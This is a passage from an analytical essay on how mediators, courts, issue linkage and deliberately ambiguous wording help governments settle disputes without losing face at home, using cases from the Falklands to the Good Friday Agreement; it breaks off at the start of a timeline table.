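Suppose A can either lose 10 by conceding or stand firm and risk a war with B. From what it has found out, the mediator estimates the chance that B would fight at either 30% or 80%. A neutral mediator that cares only about peace will recommend conceding in both cases, so A learns nothing from the advice. A mediator that is A's friend weighs the loss from conceding against the risk of war. If it counts a war as a loss of 20, standing firm has an expected loss of 6 in the first case and 16 in the second. It therefore recommends conceding only in the second case, and A can believe it. But a friend that counted a war as a loss of only 12 would be too partisan.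 It would advise A to stand firm even at 80%, so A would again learn nothing.

Kydd's example of failure is the Falklands crisis of 1982. Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's leader, General Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the islands. Galtieri replied, "The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to give it even if it were false. In June 1999, during NATO's bombing of Serbia, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while Russian officials were warning of a ground invasion. The Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, accepted NATO's latest proposals. Kydd thinks Milošević believed the Russians because they were on his side. But Milošević had also been under bombardment for months, and Kydd acknowledges a rival account in which Russia no longer shared his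 aims and the invasion threat mattered little.

Kydd cites a study by Christopher Gelpi of crises from 1918 to 1988, which found that challengers did worse when they were allied to the mediator. We would expect this if mediators are better at persuading their friends to concede. But many of those mediators were great powers that could also have threatened or rewarded their allies.

Kydd's argument is compatible with the case for a neutral mediator in Hörner and colleagues' model, because their mediator follows a plan fixed in advance and so can't exaggerate whenever it would help. A mediator who decides what to say after hearing the facts is free to exaggerate, which is the problem Kydd describes, and may need a friend of the reluctant side to deliver the warning. Such friends are rarely well informed about the opponent. Haig knew the British well because of his long association with them,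 but that association also made the Argentines distrust him.

### When the secret is what a fight would cost

Confidentiality may achieve nothing when the parties are hiding how much a fight would hurt them. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, study mediators who travel between the two sides and know only what the sides tell them. They prove that when each side's cost of fighting is secret, such a mediator can achieve only what the parties could have achieved by talking directly, whatever the mediator's bias.

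In their example, one country makes an offer to another without knowing whether fighting would cost the other 0.1 or 0.5 of the prize. If the odds of winning are even, a country with the low cost won't accept less than 0.4, while one with the high cost would accept zero. The high-cost country therefore has a reason to claim that its cost is low, and it will tell a mediator the same lie if it expects the mediator to pass it on. If it expects the mediator to keep quiet, it can safely tell the truth, but then the truth doesn't affect the offer.

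Hörner and colleagues' mediator avoids this problem because a strong party's prospects in a fight depend on its opponent's strength, so uncertainty about that strength can make the strong party settle. Its prospects don't depend on how much the opponent would suffer, so hiding that doesn't make it more willing to accept an offer.

Fey and Ramsay conclude that a mediator needs an independent source of information. Robert Gates had one in 1990, when he used American intelligence and war games to persuade India and Pakistan that neither would benefit from war. Fey and Ramsay also cite Burcu Savun's estimates that mediation succeeds 1.4% of the time when the mediator has no information of its own and 39.7% when it has a lot. But Savun measured information by embassies, trade and alliances, which also give a mediator influence, so the comparison may exaggerate the effect of information alone.

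Their own reanalysis of 688 disputes between 1937 and 1984 found no significant effect on settlement from mediators who only carried information. An experiment they count as support is less clear. Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2003) had 212 students negotiate a border crisis. Mediators who could only relay messages and act as a sounding board did not improve the students' overall results, but pairs with such a mediator reached agreement more often than pairs without one. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that a go-between has no effect.

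Fey and Ramsay's case is closer to a reputational deadlock, because how long a party will hold out depends on how much fighting would hurt it. Private conversations with a mediator are therefore unlikely to reveal which side is prepared to hold out. But neither model includes an audience that punishes a party for yielding, and a mediator can provide political cover without finding out how determined either side is.

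## Yielding to a court, an arbitrator or an international body

A party can read a mediator's proposal before accepting it, so accepting shows that it prefers those terms to a fight. But a party that goes to a court or an arbitrator promises to accept the result before knowing what it will be. If it loses, it can tell its public that it argued for better terms and is now obeying the law.

Even a tough government can promise to accept a ruling, because a government that is willing to fight over a border may also think it has the better legal case. Observers therefore learn little about its resolve from its decision to go to court. They also learn little if it loses and complies, because holding out would mean breaking its word as well as prolonging the dispute. Davis and Morse (2018), in *Protecting Trade by Legalizing Political Disputes*, review the argument that domestic groups would rather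 concede to a disinterested institution than to an adversary. Terms that look weak in a negotiated deal may therefore seem acceptable in a judgment.

### Promising to accept an unknown result

In the dispute over a prize worth 100, each side expects 40 from a fight and loses 15 in standing by yielding openly, so no settlement is acceptable to both. Suppose each would lose only 5 by complying with an arbitrator's award, and both expect an award of 50 on average. Each then expects 45 from arbitration, so both should agree to it.

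A may not comply if the arbitrator awards it only 30. Complying would leave A with 25, when it could still expect 40 from a fight, so A will comply only if it would lose at least 15 by breaking its promise. Simmons (2002) argues in *Capacity, Commitment, and Compliance* that governments that defy an award damage their reputations, but that damage may not be enough to make A comply.

The parties can avoid the problem by limiting what the arbitrator may award. If every award must give each side between 45 and 55, the loser ends up with at least 40 after subtracting its loss of standing, so it has no reason to prefer a fight. But the parties have to negotiate those limits first, and they may need to do that in private.

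### Which governments go to court

In *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement*, Allee and Huth (2006) expected leaders to use courts as cover when voluntary concessions would hurt them politically at home. They tested this on nearly 1,500 rounds of talks in 348 territorial disputes. Leaders chose a legal settlement over further negotiation more often when they were highly accountable to a domestic opposition, and when the dispute mattered a lot to the public. Simmons similarly found that governments unable to negotiate concessions for domestic reasons were more likely to commit themselves to arbitration.

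Legal settlement looks rarer if one counts rounds of talks instead of disputes. According to Davis and Morse, governments took 18 of the 82 territorial disputes between 1960 and 2000 (22%) to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states. But Allee and Huth's disputes averaged more than four rounds of talks each, so even if a fifth of them had gone to court, leaders would have chosen that route in only about one round in twenty.

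Accountable governments may also favor courts for other reasons. Many are democracies, which may trust judges more. Governments may also want to protect trade. Using data on 190 countries from 1960 to 2013, Davis and Morse found that governments were more likely to file ICJ cases against important trading partners. They argue that a lawsuit isolates a dispute before it can damage trade. A government could want both to protect its trade and to have political cover.

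An online survey of 494 Indians about a fictitious border dispute provides more direct evidence that the cover works. Respondents were more willing to support territorial concessions if an international court had been involved. The court's involvement also affected how fair they thought the compromise was.

### Larger and more one-sided concessions

A court can give political cover to a party that has to yield and make the other side's promises easier to trust. Beardsley and Lo (2014), in *Third-Party Conflict Management and the Willingness to Make Concessions*, tried to separate these effects by looking at who was conceding.

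In a dispute, the challenger is the state that wants to change the existing situation, and the defender is the one that benefits from it. A challenger that concedes gives up a claim to something it doesn't have, so it mainly needs an explanation for its public. A defender that concedes has to hand something over, and it may worry that the challenger will come back for more. Beardsley and Lo therefore take it as a sign of political cover if a procedure helps challengers concede, and as a sign that the procedure makes promises more believable if it helps defenders concede.

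| | Legal procedures | Mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Concessions by challengers | Much more likely, including major one-sided ones | More likely, but only minor ones |
| Concessions by defenders | Much more likely, including major one-sided ones | No improvement |
| Where it best enables one-sided concessions | Disputes with a history of failed settlement attempts | Highly salient disputes, for challengers |

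The results in the last row fit the theory, because failed attempts create distrust and salient disputes make political cover more necessary. But the division between challengers and defenders is rough. Handing over territory is at least as hard to justify at home as dropping a claim, so political cover may also explain some of the courts' success with defenders.

The comparison with mediation has another weakness. Judges can award everything to one side, while a mediator needs both sides to agree to the terms, so the legal procedure itself partly explains one-sided results. Governments that agree to go to court may also be more willing to concede than those that accept only mediation.

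### Telling the loser that it was partly right

Judges can make a defeat easier to accept by finding for the loser on some points. Creamer (2016), in *Dilemmas of Delegation*, studied this at the World Trade Organization (WTO), where panels of experts rule on complaints that a member's laws break trade rules. Most complaints contain several claims, and Creamer measured the share of findings that favoured the losing government, which she calls *validation*. Ministers can show these findings to legislators as proof that they defended the country's interests, and say that the changes the ruling still requires are unavoidable.

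In March 2012, for example, the WTO's Appellate Body found that some American support for the aircraft maker Boeing broke the rules. The European Commission, which had brought the complaint, welcomed the decision as a victory. The American trade representative called it a "tremendous victory" too, because the WTO had rejected other parts of the complaint.

Canada used a mixed ruling to change its patent law. The European Union had challenged two exceptions for makers of generic drugs. One let them seek regulatory approval before a patent expired, and the other let them stockpile their products during the patent's last six months. In 2000 a panel upheld the first and rejected the second. Canada gave up the stockpiling exception, but its officials treated the ruling as a victory because they had kept the exception that mattered more to the generic drug industry.

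Creamer then looked at 125 disputes in which the losing government had to change something. By the end of 2014, 55% had ended in compliance, after an average of 387 days. Another 21% had ended in a negotiated solution, after an average of about four years, and 23% were still unresolved.

When compliance required legislation, governments with more validation complied sooner. They were also slightly more likely to resolve the dispute at all, although this was statistically significant only when Creamer excluded rulings in which the government had lost on every point. When ministers or agencies could act alone, validation made no observable difference. Compliance is harder when it depends on a legislature, as in an American dispute with Japan over steel. The Department of Commerce issued a new decision in 2002, but Congress had still not amended the relevant law in 2015, even though the executive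 said it supported the change.

Political cover is one possible explanation, but a government that wins on some points also has fewer laws to change. Each change to a law has to get through the legislature, while a single agency can often make all its changes at once. Having less to change would therefore speed up legislation more than executive action, which is the pattern Creamer found.

Governments that lost on every point also complied surprisingly fast. In these 34 disputes, compliance took less than two years on average, about half as long as in disputes where the government had won something. All but two were resolved. Creamer suggests that many of these governments had weak cases and litigated anyway because they wanted a ruling to blame. If so, a total defeat can provide enough cover for a change the government already wants to make.

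### The *Rainbow Warrior*

On 10 July 1985, French secret agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour, killing a photographer. New Zealand caught two of the agents, Alain Mafart and Dominique Prieur, who pleaded guilty to manslaughter and received ten-year sentences. France wanted its officers back, and New Zealand complained that the French were obstructing its exports to pressure it. Neither government could easily give way. If New Zealand had released the agents, it would have looked as if it was exchanging prisoners for trade. If France had stopped seeking their release, it would have abandoned two officers who had followed orders.

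In June 1986 both governments asked UN Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar to rule on the whole affair and promised to accept his decision. He ruled on 6 July.

| Issue | New Zealand's position | France's position | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | Wanted one | Willing to give one | A formal and unqualified apology |
| Compensation | At least $9 million | At most $4 million | $7 million |
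| The two agents | No release to freedom | Immediate return | Three years at a French military base on an isolated island outside Europe |
| Trade | Wanted assurances on its exports to Europe | Denied any link, but willing to give some assurances | France not to oppose specified imports of butter or obstruct those of lamb |

France had therefore agreed before the ruling to apologise and give some trade assurances, and Pérez de Cuéllar could choose a sum between the two sides' figures. The governments had probably agreed on more in private, since they had already negotiated directly and neither is likely to have let an outsider decide entirely alone what happened to the agents.

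The ruling let New Zealand's prime minister, David Lange, say that the agents were still in custody and that he had transferred them because the head of the United Nations had told him to. France could say that its officers were out of prison and present the apology as compliance with a United Nations ruling instead of a surrender to a much smaller country.

The arrangement provided political cover for longer than it kept the agents in custody. They went to Hao, an atoll in French Polynesia, but France brought Mafart home for medical treatment in December 1987 and Prieur in May 1988, and sent neither back. In 1990 an arbitration tribunal found that France had broken its obligations, but it did not order the agents' return because the three years they were supposed to spend on Hao had already passed.

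### Rulings that the loser refuses

France and New Zealand had both asked for a ruling, but China had not when the Philippines took it to arbitration over the South China Sea in 2013. The Philippines could do this because both countries belonged to the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which lets one member start certain cases without the other's consent. China refused to take part. In Maritime Review's *UN Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) Ruling on South China Sea*, the caption to a photograph of a July 2015 hearing names the arbitrators and the Philippine team but nobody representing China.

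On 12 July 2016 the tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea. China declared the award null and void. Chinese leaders had rejected the tribunal from the start, so they could hardly have presented compliance as keeping their word. They would have seemed to be giving in to the Philippines and its ally, the United States.

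The award also made compromise more awkward for the winner. Rodrigo Duterte, who had become president of the Philippines less than two weeks before it was issued, set it aside to improve relations with Beijing, and critics at home accused him of giving up what the country had won. A government that might have to compromise later should consider that risk before it sues.

Two territorial cases from May 2025 show a similar contrast. The ICJ ordered Venezuela not to hold elections for Essequibo, a region that Guyana governs and Venezuela claims. Venezuela, which denies that the court has jurisdiction, held them anyway. The court also upheld Equatorial Guinea's title to three small islands that Gabon claimed. Those two countries had agreed to go to court and had asked it only which legal titles applied, leaving their maritime boundary to later negotiations.

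Even governments that accept a court's authority may not want to risk a bad result. The Carter Center's *Solving Territorial Conflicts* describes border judgments as unpredictable and says that political leaders are often unwilling to risk losing territory. Governments can also leave the system, as the United States did in 1986 when it withdrew from the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction because of a case about its support for rebels in Nicaragua. Governments' good record of complying with judgments is therefore partly a result of selection, since they tend to submit disputes that they can accept losing.

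Selection is weaker at the WTO, where a government can't block a complaint against it, and rulings there are less effective at resolving the disputes in which governments most need political cover. In *Dispute Settlement as Rule Clarification or Enforcement*, Sattler, Spilker and Bernauer (2010) found that WTO disputes from 1995 to 2006 were more likely to escalate at every stage, including from the ruling to a further fight over compliance, if they involved powerful domestic interests. Research quoted on the blog Summary, Judgment measured compliance by whether trade recovered after a ruling, not by what governments reported, and found less compliance where more domestic actors could block a change in policy. Partial validation may help a government persuade such opponents, but they can still block the change.

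## Trading across issues so that each side can claim a gain

A government that obeys a court has an excuse for its concession but may have no gain to point to. *Linkage* can provide one by tying two or more issues together, so that a gain on one makes up for a loss on another.

Suppose A and B disagree about two issues, X and Y. A's audience assigns 70 of 100 points to X and 30 to Y, while B's audience does the reverse. If A and B split both issues evenly, each gets 50 points and looks as if it gave way on what matters most to its public. If A gets all of X and B gets all of Y, each gets 70 points and can announce a victory.

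Trading across issues can end a deadlock even if it doesn't reduce either side's loss of face. Suppose again that each side expects 40 from a fight and that yielding openly lowers its standing by 15. An even split is then worth only 35 to each, so they fight, but the trade is worth 55. The trade will probably reduce the loss of face too, because even a tough party would give up what its public cares about least to get what it cares about most. But the public has to see the gain, and Khrushchev could not boast about the link between Cuba and the missiles in Turkey because it was secret.

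### Choosing the issues

Negotiators can often choose which issues to negotiate. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, argues that adding or removing an issue can create, widen or destroy the range of possible settlements, and can also let a powerful party gain at the other's expense.

The dispute over a single prize worth 100 had no settlement range when each side lost 15 by yielding. Now suppose A can also hand over something else, issue Y.

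| What A adds to the deal | Smallest share of the prize A accepts | Largest share B will give | Shares that suit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55 | 45 | None |
| Y, worth 5 to A and 20 to B | 60 | 65 | 60 to 65 |
| The same, but A also loses 10 in standing by giving up Y | 70 | 65 | None |

The two sides started 10 apart, so Y helps only if B gains at least 10 more from it than A loses, counting A's loss of face.

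Adding an issue can also ruin a deal that was possible without it. When each side lost only 5 by yielding, any share of the prize for A from 45 to 55 suited both. If B then insists on a further concession that is worth 5 to B but reduces A's payoff by 20, A needs at least 65 of the prize and B will give at most 60, so no division suits both. The parties should leave that issue for another time.

To find useful trades, each side can rank the issues by how much its audience cares about them, and show the ranking to a mediator if it doesn't trust the other side. The best issues to add are those the two sides rank very differently. It also helps if outsiders can see why the issues belong together, since an unrelated payment may look like a bribe. But Sebenius warns of unintended complexity and unforeseen connections between issues, so a short list is safer.

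Every item should stay provisional until the parties agree on the whole package. If one side makes its concession first and the talks then fail, it has conceded for nothing. The parties should also publish everything at once. If news of a side's concession comes out a week before news of its gain, its leaders will spend that week explaining a defeat. Each government should announce its own gains and let the other explain what it gave up. Legislatures should vote on the package as a whole, or they may approve the gains and reject the concessions.

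### Who can propose the trade

The political scientist James Morrow argued in 1992 that offering to link another issue to the dispute during a crisis can look like weakness. A party that dreads a fight has the most reason to offer something extra to avoid one. Its opponent may therefore respond by holding out for more, so parties that would gain from a trade may decide not to suggest it.

For example, if 60% of weak parties and 10% of tough ones would offer to link two issues, an opponent who thought a party was 30% likely to be weak should raise that estimate to 72% after receiving such an offer. If a mediator proposes the same trade, or if an agenda that predates the dispute covers both issues, weak and tough parties both discuss it, so the opponent learns nothing from the fact that they are discussing it. It may still learn something from what they accept.

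The risk of looking weak doesn't always stop parties from making offers. In *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, Trager (2024) models talks in which both sides share the benefits of avoiding a conflict. The parties still offer compromises, even though doing so makes the opponent think they would concede more.

### Farmers, exporters and a single package

International trade talks often have a standing agenda. The main forum was the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) until the WTO replaced it in 1995. GATT members negotiated over many products in long "rounds". Japan and the European Union had powerful farm lobbies that opposed food imports, but their manufacturers and service companies stood to gain from freer trade.

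In *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*, Davis (2001) examined 267 cases between 1970 and 1999 in which the United States negotiated with Japan or the EU over barriers to a particular farm product. She rated the link between farming and other sectors from 0, for talks about farming alone, to 3, for talks in which no sector could be settled unless all were. She estimated how much each feature of the talks changed the probability of major liberalisation, holding the others constant.

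| Feature of the talks | Japan | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Strong link to other sectors, compared with none | Up 70 points | Up 41 points |
| GATT ruling against the policy | Up 66 points | No significant effect |
| Strong American threat, compared with none | Up 38 points | No significant effect |

The Japanese results also suggest that links made it politically safer to yield. When the United States made a specific threat, the predicted chance of major liberalisation was 15% if the ruling Liberal Democratic Party held 40% of the seats in the lower house, and 74% if it held 60%. Giving in to a threat was apparently too politically risky for a weak government. The effect of a link, however, did not depend significantly on the party's strength. Japanese politicians and officials told Davis that the gains from a broad round helped them explain painful agreements.

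A link between issues works only if the people who stand to gain believe they will get nothing unless the whole package passes. In the Tokyo Round of the 1970s, governments could pick and choose among ten agreements. Schoppa recounts in *Agricultural Trade* that Europe refused to change its farm policy and Japan kept quotas on goods ranging from rice to canned pineapples.

The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, was supposed to produce a single package. Latin American governments reinforced this link between issues in 1990 by walking out of a Brussels meeting and refusing to negotiate on anything unless the United States, the EU and Japan agreed to open up farm trade. The next year GATT's director-general, Arthur Dunkel, drafted a text that tied all the negotiations together. Japan's export association immediately endorsed it and urged the government to be more flexible on farming. In 1993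 Japan ended its ban on rice imports.

In Davis's account, the agenda and Dunkel's draft helped make the link believable. They would also have helped with Morrow's problem, because Japan could discuss trading farm concessions for industrial gains without having proposed the trade.

The size of these effects is less certain than it appears from the figures. The Uruguay Round was the only trade round in the strongest category, so the estimates partly reflect whatever else was different about it. Davis also measured how governments organised the talks, not whether anyone offered a particular trade. But the case studies in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (Davis 2004) support her explanation by tracing how linking issues changed which groups lobbied and how governments made policy.

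### Offers of trade in alliance talks

Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, compared alliance negotiations in which someone offered trade cooperation with otherwise similar negotiations in which nobody did. He included failed negotiations because a list of signed treaties leaves out the offers that failed. In his dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, he reports that such offers raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points between 1860 and 1945. Historians may not have recorded some offers made in failed talks. Allowing for this, he calculated that the effect was at most 23 points.

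For 1815 to 1859, he found that trade offers instead lowered the probability of agreement by 51 percentage points. That estimate comes from very few cases, but the difference has a plausible explanation. Free trade became an accepted tool of European diplomacy only after Britain and France signed a commercial treaty in 1860. Before then, the British free-trade campaigner Richard Cobden had thought it better not to press the idea on foreigners, because protectionists abroad would portray its supporters as partisans of England. A leader open to that charge could not present a trade offer as a gain at home.

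Such offers were also rare. In 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945, he found only 12 offers of trade and 8 of aid. One of the unsuccessful offers came in 1877, when the British prime minister, Lord Beaconsfield, asked Austria-Hungary how much money it wanted for an alliance against Russia. The small number fits Morrow's argument, but trade offers may also have been rare because concessions could be unpopular at home and hard to administer. Governments may also have made offers mainly when they already expected to agree. States discussing an alliance usually have less face to lose to each other than opponents in a crisis.

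### Limiting how often a party can call something vital

To trade across issues, the parties must learn what each cares about most, but each has a reason to claim that everything is vital. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005; published in *Econometrica* in 2007) proposes rationing these claims.

Suppose two people have to make two yes-or-no decisions together. Each person may be for or against each proposal, and may care about it a little or a lot, with all four combinations equally likely. When they disagree, the one who cares more should get their way, but both will say they care a lot. They may as well toss a coin. When one of them does care more, the toss gives the wrong result half the time.

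Now each person has to label one decision important and the other minor. If they disagree about a proposal, the person who labelled it important wins, and if their labels match, they toss a coin. Someone who lied about the labels would only be more likely to lose the decision they care about more. Jackson and Sonnenschein calculate that this cuts the errors by half. Some errors remain because a person who cares equally about both decisions still has to give them different labels.

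A party may call only as many issues vital as people in its position usually find vital, say a quarter. With enough issues, that limit will be close to the truth, so honest parties rarely have to misstate their priorities. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the share of wrong decisions approaches zero as the number of issues grows, without any payments between the parties. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) loosened one of the original paper's bounds but confirmed its main theorem. For bargaining between two parties, *A note on linked bargaining* describes a refinement that makes the remaining losses shrink much faster as issues are added.

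Rationing how many issues each party can insist on might also protect reputations. If the rules allow every party to insist on only a quarter of the issues, even tough parties have to give way on some, so observers learn little from any one concession.

But the proof assumes that the value of winning one issue doesn't depend on what happens on the others. That is false for a government that believes a retreat in one place would damage its credibility everywhere, as Schelling described Washington thinking about Berlin. Whoever sets the quota also has to know how often issues are really vital. With only a few issues, a party may happen to have more vital ones than the quota allows.

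### How packages fail

A package that benefits a country can still badly hurt some of its people. In the two-issue example, suppose 70% of A's audience cares only about X and 30% only about Y. A's 70 points then give most of the public everything it wanted and the rest nothing. The losers may be able to block the deal, particularly if they have allies in powerful positions. Davis estimates that when France, a strong opponent of farm reform, held the presidency of the EU's Council in both the first and last years of a negotiation, the chance of no liberalisation rose by 52 percentage points. Governments can use some of the gains to compensate the losers. When Japan ratified the Uruguay Round's farm agreement, it also passed a $6 billion package for rural areas.

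Linkage also gives a party a reason to invent issues. If B makes a claim it doesn't care about, and A gives up 10 points to get B to drop it, A gains nothing in return. A quota on vital claims makes this harder, because B would have to use up part of its quota on the invented issue. But B could still fill the list with invented issues and give way on those. The parties should therefore agree on the list before they start trading, and ask whether B ever put money or effort into the claim before the talks began. Inventing an issue can also backfire, because if B's leaders persuade the public that the claim matters, they will lose face by dropping it.

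The whole package may also collapse if one side breaks part of it. Suppose A hands over Y and B then refuses to give up X. A's leaders have no victory to announce, and they will want to take Y back if they can. The prospect of losing Y may deter B from cheating, but linking the issues also means a minor quarrel can bring down the entire deal. If a package has ten parts, each with an independent 5% chance of breaking down, and any breakdown ends the agreement, the chance of collapse is about 40%.

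Linking issues may still make agreements more durable if it gives each side more to lose. Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, tested this on buffer states, which lie between two rivals and are prone to invasion. His dissertation reports that buffer states in alliances with trade provisions were invaded and occupied less often than those with other alliance arrangements, and that their allies violated the terms less often. But governments may have offered trade mainly to allies they already intended to defend, so the trade provisions may not fully explain the difference.

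The parties can make the package less likely to collapse by writing down which parts depend on each other, so that a dispute over one part doesn't automatically suspend the rest. They can also exchange concessions in matching stages, which limits what either side can lose if the other stops.

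## Wording an agreement so that each side can read it its own way

If the parties can't find a second issue to trade, or can't be seen yielding on the first whatever they get in return, they can sign a text that leaves the disputed point open. Diplomats use the term *constructive ambiguity* for wording that deliberately lets each side read an agreement in its own favour. Neither side has to announce a concession, because each can tell its public that it got what it wanted.

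### Ways to leave a point open

The best-known example is the UN Security Council's *Resolution 242 (1967)*. In June 1967 Israel captured the West Bank, the Gaza Strip, the Golan Heights and the Sinai peninsula, and that November the resolution called for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text has neither "the" nor "all" before "territories", so Israel maintains that it may keep some of the territories. According to Fanack's *UNSC Resolution 242* (1967), almost every other UN member takes the phrase to mean all of them.

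The versions of an agreement in different languages may not match. In French, the same phrase is "des territoires occupés", and *des* includes the definite article. Milestone Documents' *UN Security Council Resolution 242 on the Arab-Israeli Conflict* points out that the Council voted on the English version, which helps Israel. But French was also a working language of the United Nations, so supporters of full withdrawal can also cite an official text.

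Two clauses can also support opposite readings. The resolution's preamble emphasises "the inadmissibility of the acquisition of territory by war", which supports a full withdrawal. A later clause affirms every state's right to "secure and recognized boundaries", which supports moving borders that Israel considers indefensible. The resolution does not rank one above the other. In *Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution*, the geographer Itay Fischhendler (2008) finds sharper conflicts in some natural resource treaties, which contain contradictory principles for sharing a resource and are vague about how to settle the contradiction.

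When President Richard Nixon visited China in February 1972, the United States still recognised the government on Taiwan as the government of all China. The two sides could not agree about the island, so each stated its own position in the Shanghai Communiqué. In the text on the Chinese Foreign Ministry's website, China rejects "two Chinas" and any suggestion that Taiwan's status is undecided, and the United States "acknowledges" that all Chinese people, in Taiwan and on the mainland, consider the island part of a single China.

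Acknowledging a claim can mean accepting it or merely noting that someone makes it. PBS observes that the American sentence in the 1972 communiqué also avoids the question of who should govern the one China. In the 1979 communiqué that established diplomatic relations, which the CIA has published, Washington "acknowledges the Chinese position". The Chinese version uses *chengren*, which usually means "recognise", where the 1972 Chinese version used a weaker verb.

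The parties can also leave an issue out of the agreement. The 1998 agreement on Northern Ireland has no provision for what should happen if the devolved government collapses, as FactCheckNI notes. But readers can draw conclusions from an omission when they expect a mention. Just before Nixon and his hosts published the communiqué, Secretary of State William Rogers objected that the draft named every American defence treaty partner in Asia except Taiwan. Readers would have concluded that Washington was abandoning the island.

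### A letter to China and a confession to North Korea

On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died, and the damaged American plane landed without permission on the island of Hainan, where China detained its crew of 24. China demanded an apology, but the United States blamed the Chinese pilot and would not give one.

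The two sides settled on a letter from the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher. In *Letter from Ambassador Prueher to Chinese Minister of Foreign Affairs Tang* (2001), Prueher asked the minister to tell the Chinese people and the pilot's family that "we are very sorry for their loss". He was also "very sorry" that the plane had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance. He did not accept blame for the collision, and he described the landing as an emergency in which the crew had followed international procedures.

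"Sorry" can express guilt or sympathy. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'Very Sorry' Proves to Be Key Phrase*, the Americans broke the stalemate by adding "very", which gave Beijing a phrase it could translate as an acceptable apology. A senior American diplomat told the Los Angeles Times (2001) that the two sides had negotiated the final wording entirely in English. There was no agreed Chinese text, so the Chinese government could issue its own translation. No major English-language newspaper in China printed the original.

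Each public therefore heard a different story. The Washington Times (2001) told Americans that President George W. Bush had "stopped far short of the apology demanded by China". The Chinese account, carried by Reuters, put the American expressions of sorrow next to a demand that Washington take full responsibility. The two stories never converged. *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States* (Tang, 2009), a memoir by China's former foreign minister, carried an introductory note warning that he made no concession to the American point of view. By then the disagreement did little harm, because the crew had been home for eight years and neither side had anything left to do under the letter.

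In 1968 the United States went further and signed a confession that it disowned in the same meeting. That January, North Korea had seized the USS *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship. One sailor died, and North Korea refused to free the other 82 until the United States signed a document admitting espionage and apologising for it.

The Americans first tried an ambiguous signature. Their negotiator, General Gilbert Woodward, would write across the North Korean document that he had received the crew, and then sign. North Korea could claim that he had signed its confession, while Washington could say he had signed only the statement he had written. The North Korean negotiator understood the plan and called it a "petty stratagem", according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Korea to the Department of State*.

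Instead, on 23 December, Woodward read out a statement and then signed the document as it stood. In the statement, the text of which is in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Korea*, he denied that the ship had done anything illegal. He said the North Koreans had written the document and that he was signing it "to free the crew and only to free the crew". According to Stars and Stripes, he told reporters afterwards that he did not consider this a humiliation.

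North Korea refused a subtle evasion but accepted a flat contradiction, probably because it controlled what its people heard. It could leave Woodward's speech out of the news, but anyone who saw a photograph of the altered document would notice an extra sentence in English across it.

### Why it can work when nobody at the table is fooled

The negotiators in all these cases knew the other side would read the text differently. They could accept this because each government worried mainly about its own public. In the 1994 peace treaty between Israel and Jordan, one phrase served both publics.

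Jordan wanted Israel to recognise its right to water from the Jordan and Yarmouk rivers. Israel feared that a "right" would grow with Jordan's population and wanted to promise only fixed quantities. Fischhendler, Wolf and Eckstein, in *The Role of Creative Language in Addressing Political Asymmetries*, describe how the phrase "rightful allocation" ended the deadlock. It gave Jordan a reference to rights while Israel owed only what the treaty specified. The countries also disagreed about whether Jordan had any claim to the Sea of Galilee, Israel's main reservoir. Jordan was going to receive water from the lake, so the two sides described the source as the Jordan River just upstream of a set of gates, without naming the lake.

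Fischhendler and colleagues call the result "virtual consent", because each side could assume that its own language dominated the treaty. Fischhendler argues that some of the ambiguity was meant to let each government present the treaty differently at home and defuse opposition. The opponent isn't deceived, but it learns little about the other side's resolve because it doesn't see that side give in on the disputed point.

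Postponing a dispute can also make it easier to resolve. Countries have less reason to fight over water if they can produce more of it, and Israel plans to meet 70% of its water needs through desalination by 2040, according to Harvard's Program on Negotiation. New leaders may also care less about the dispute, or the public may get used to peace.

Vague wording is risky because something may later force the parties to decide what the words mean. In the dispute over a prize worth 100, suppose vague wording spares each side the loss of 15 at signing. If there is a showdown later, one side has to give way after telling its public that it had won, and it loses 30. If both sides are equally likely to give way, each side's expected loss is 15 times the probability of a showdown. A settlement exists only if the two expected losses add up to 20 or less, so the probability of a showdown can't be more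 than two thirds.

Real negotiators will often sign even when the chance of a showdown is higher. If each side is 80% sure that its own reading would prevail, it expects to lose only 6 even if a showdown is certain, so a settlement looks easy. Over-optimism about a text therefore helps the parties agree, unlike over-optimism about a war, which makes them refuse to settle. At least one of them will get a bad surprise later, but leaders who expect to be out of office by then have even less reason to worry.

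### The weapons clause in Northern Ireland

The Good Friday Agreement of 10 April 1998 was meant to end thirty years of violence in which about 3,500 people had died. Under it, unionists, who want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, would share power with nationalists, who want a united Ireland. The nationalists included Sinn Féin, the party allied to the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which still had its weapons.

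The parties promised to "use any influence they may have" to achieve the disarmament of all paramilitary groups within two years of the referendums on the agreement, "in the context of the implementation of the overall settlement". They did not write that the IRA had to disarm before Sinn Féin could join the government, so Sinn Féin argued that it owed only its best efforts and that disarmament depended on other reforms. David Trimble, the leader of the Ulster Unionists, had a letter in which the British prime minister, Tony Blair, took the view that disarmament should begin straight away. According to *North parties trapped by decommissioning ambiguity*, a 1999 column in The Irish Times, the letter was supposed to limit defections from Trimble's party.

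| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 1998 | Voters approve the agreement |
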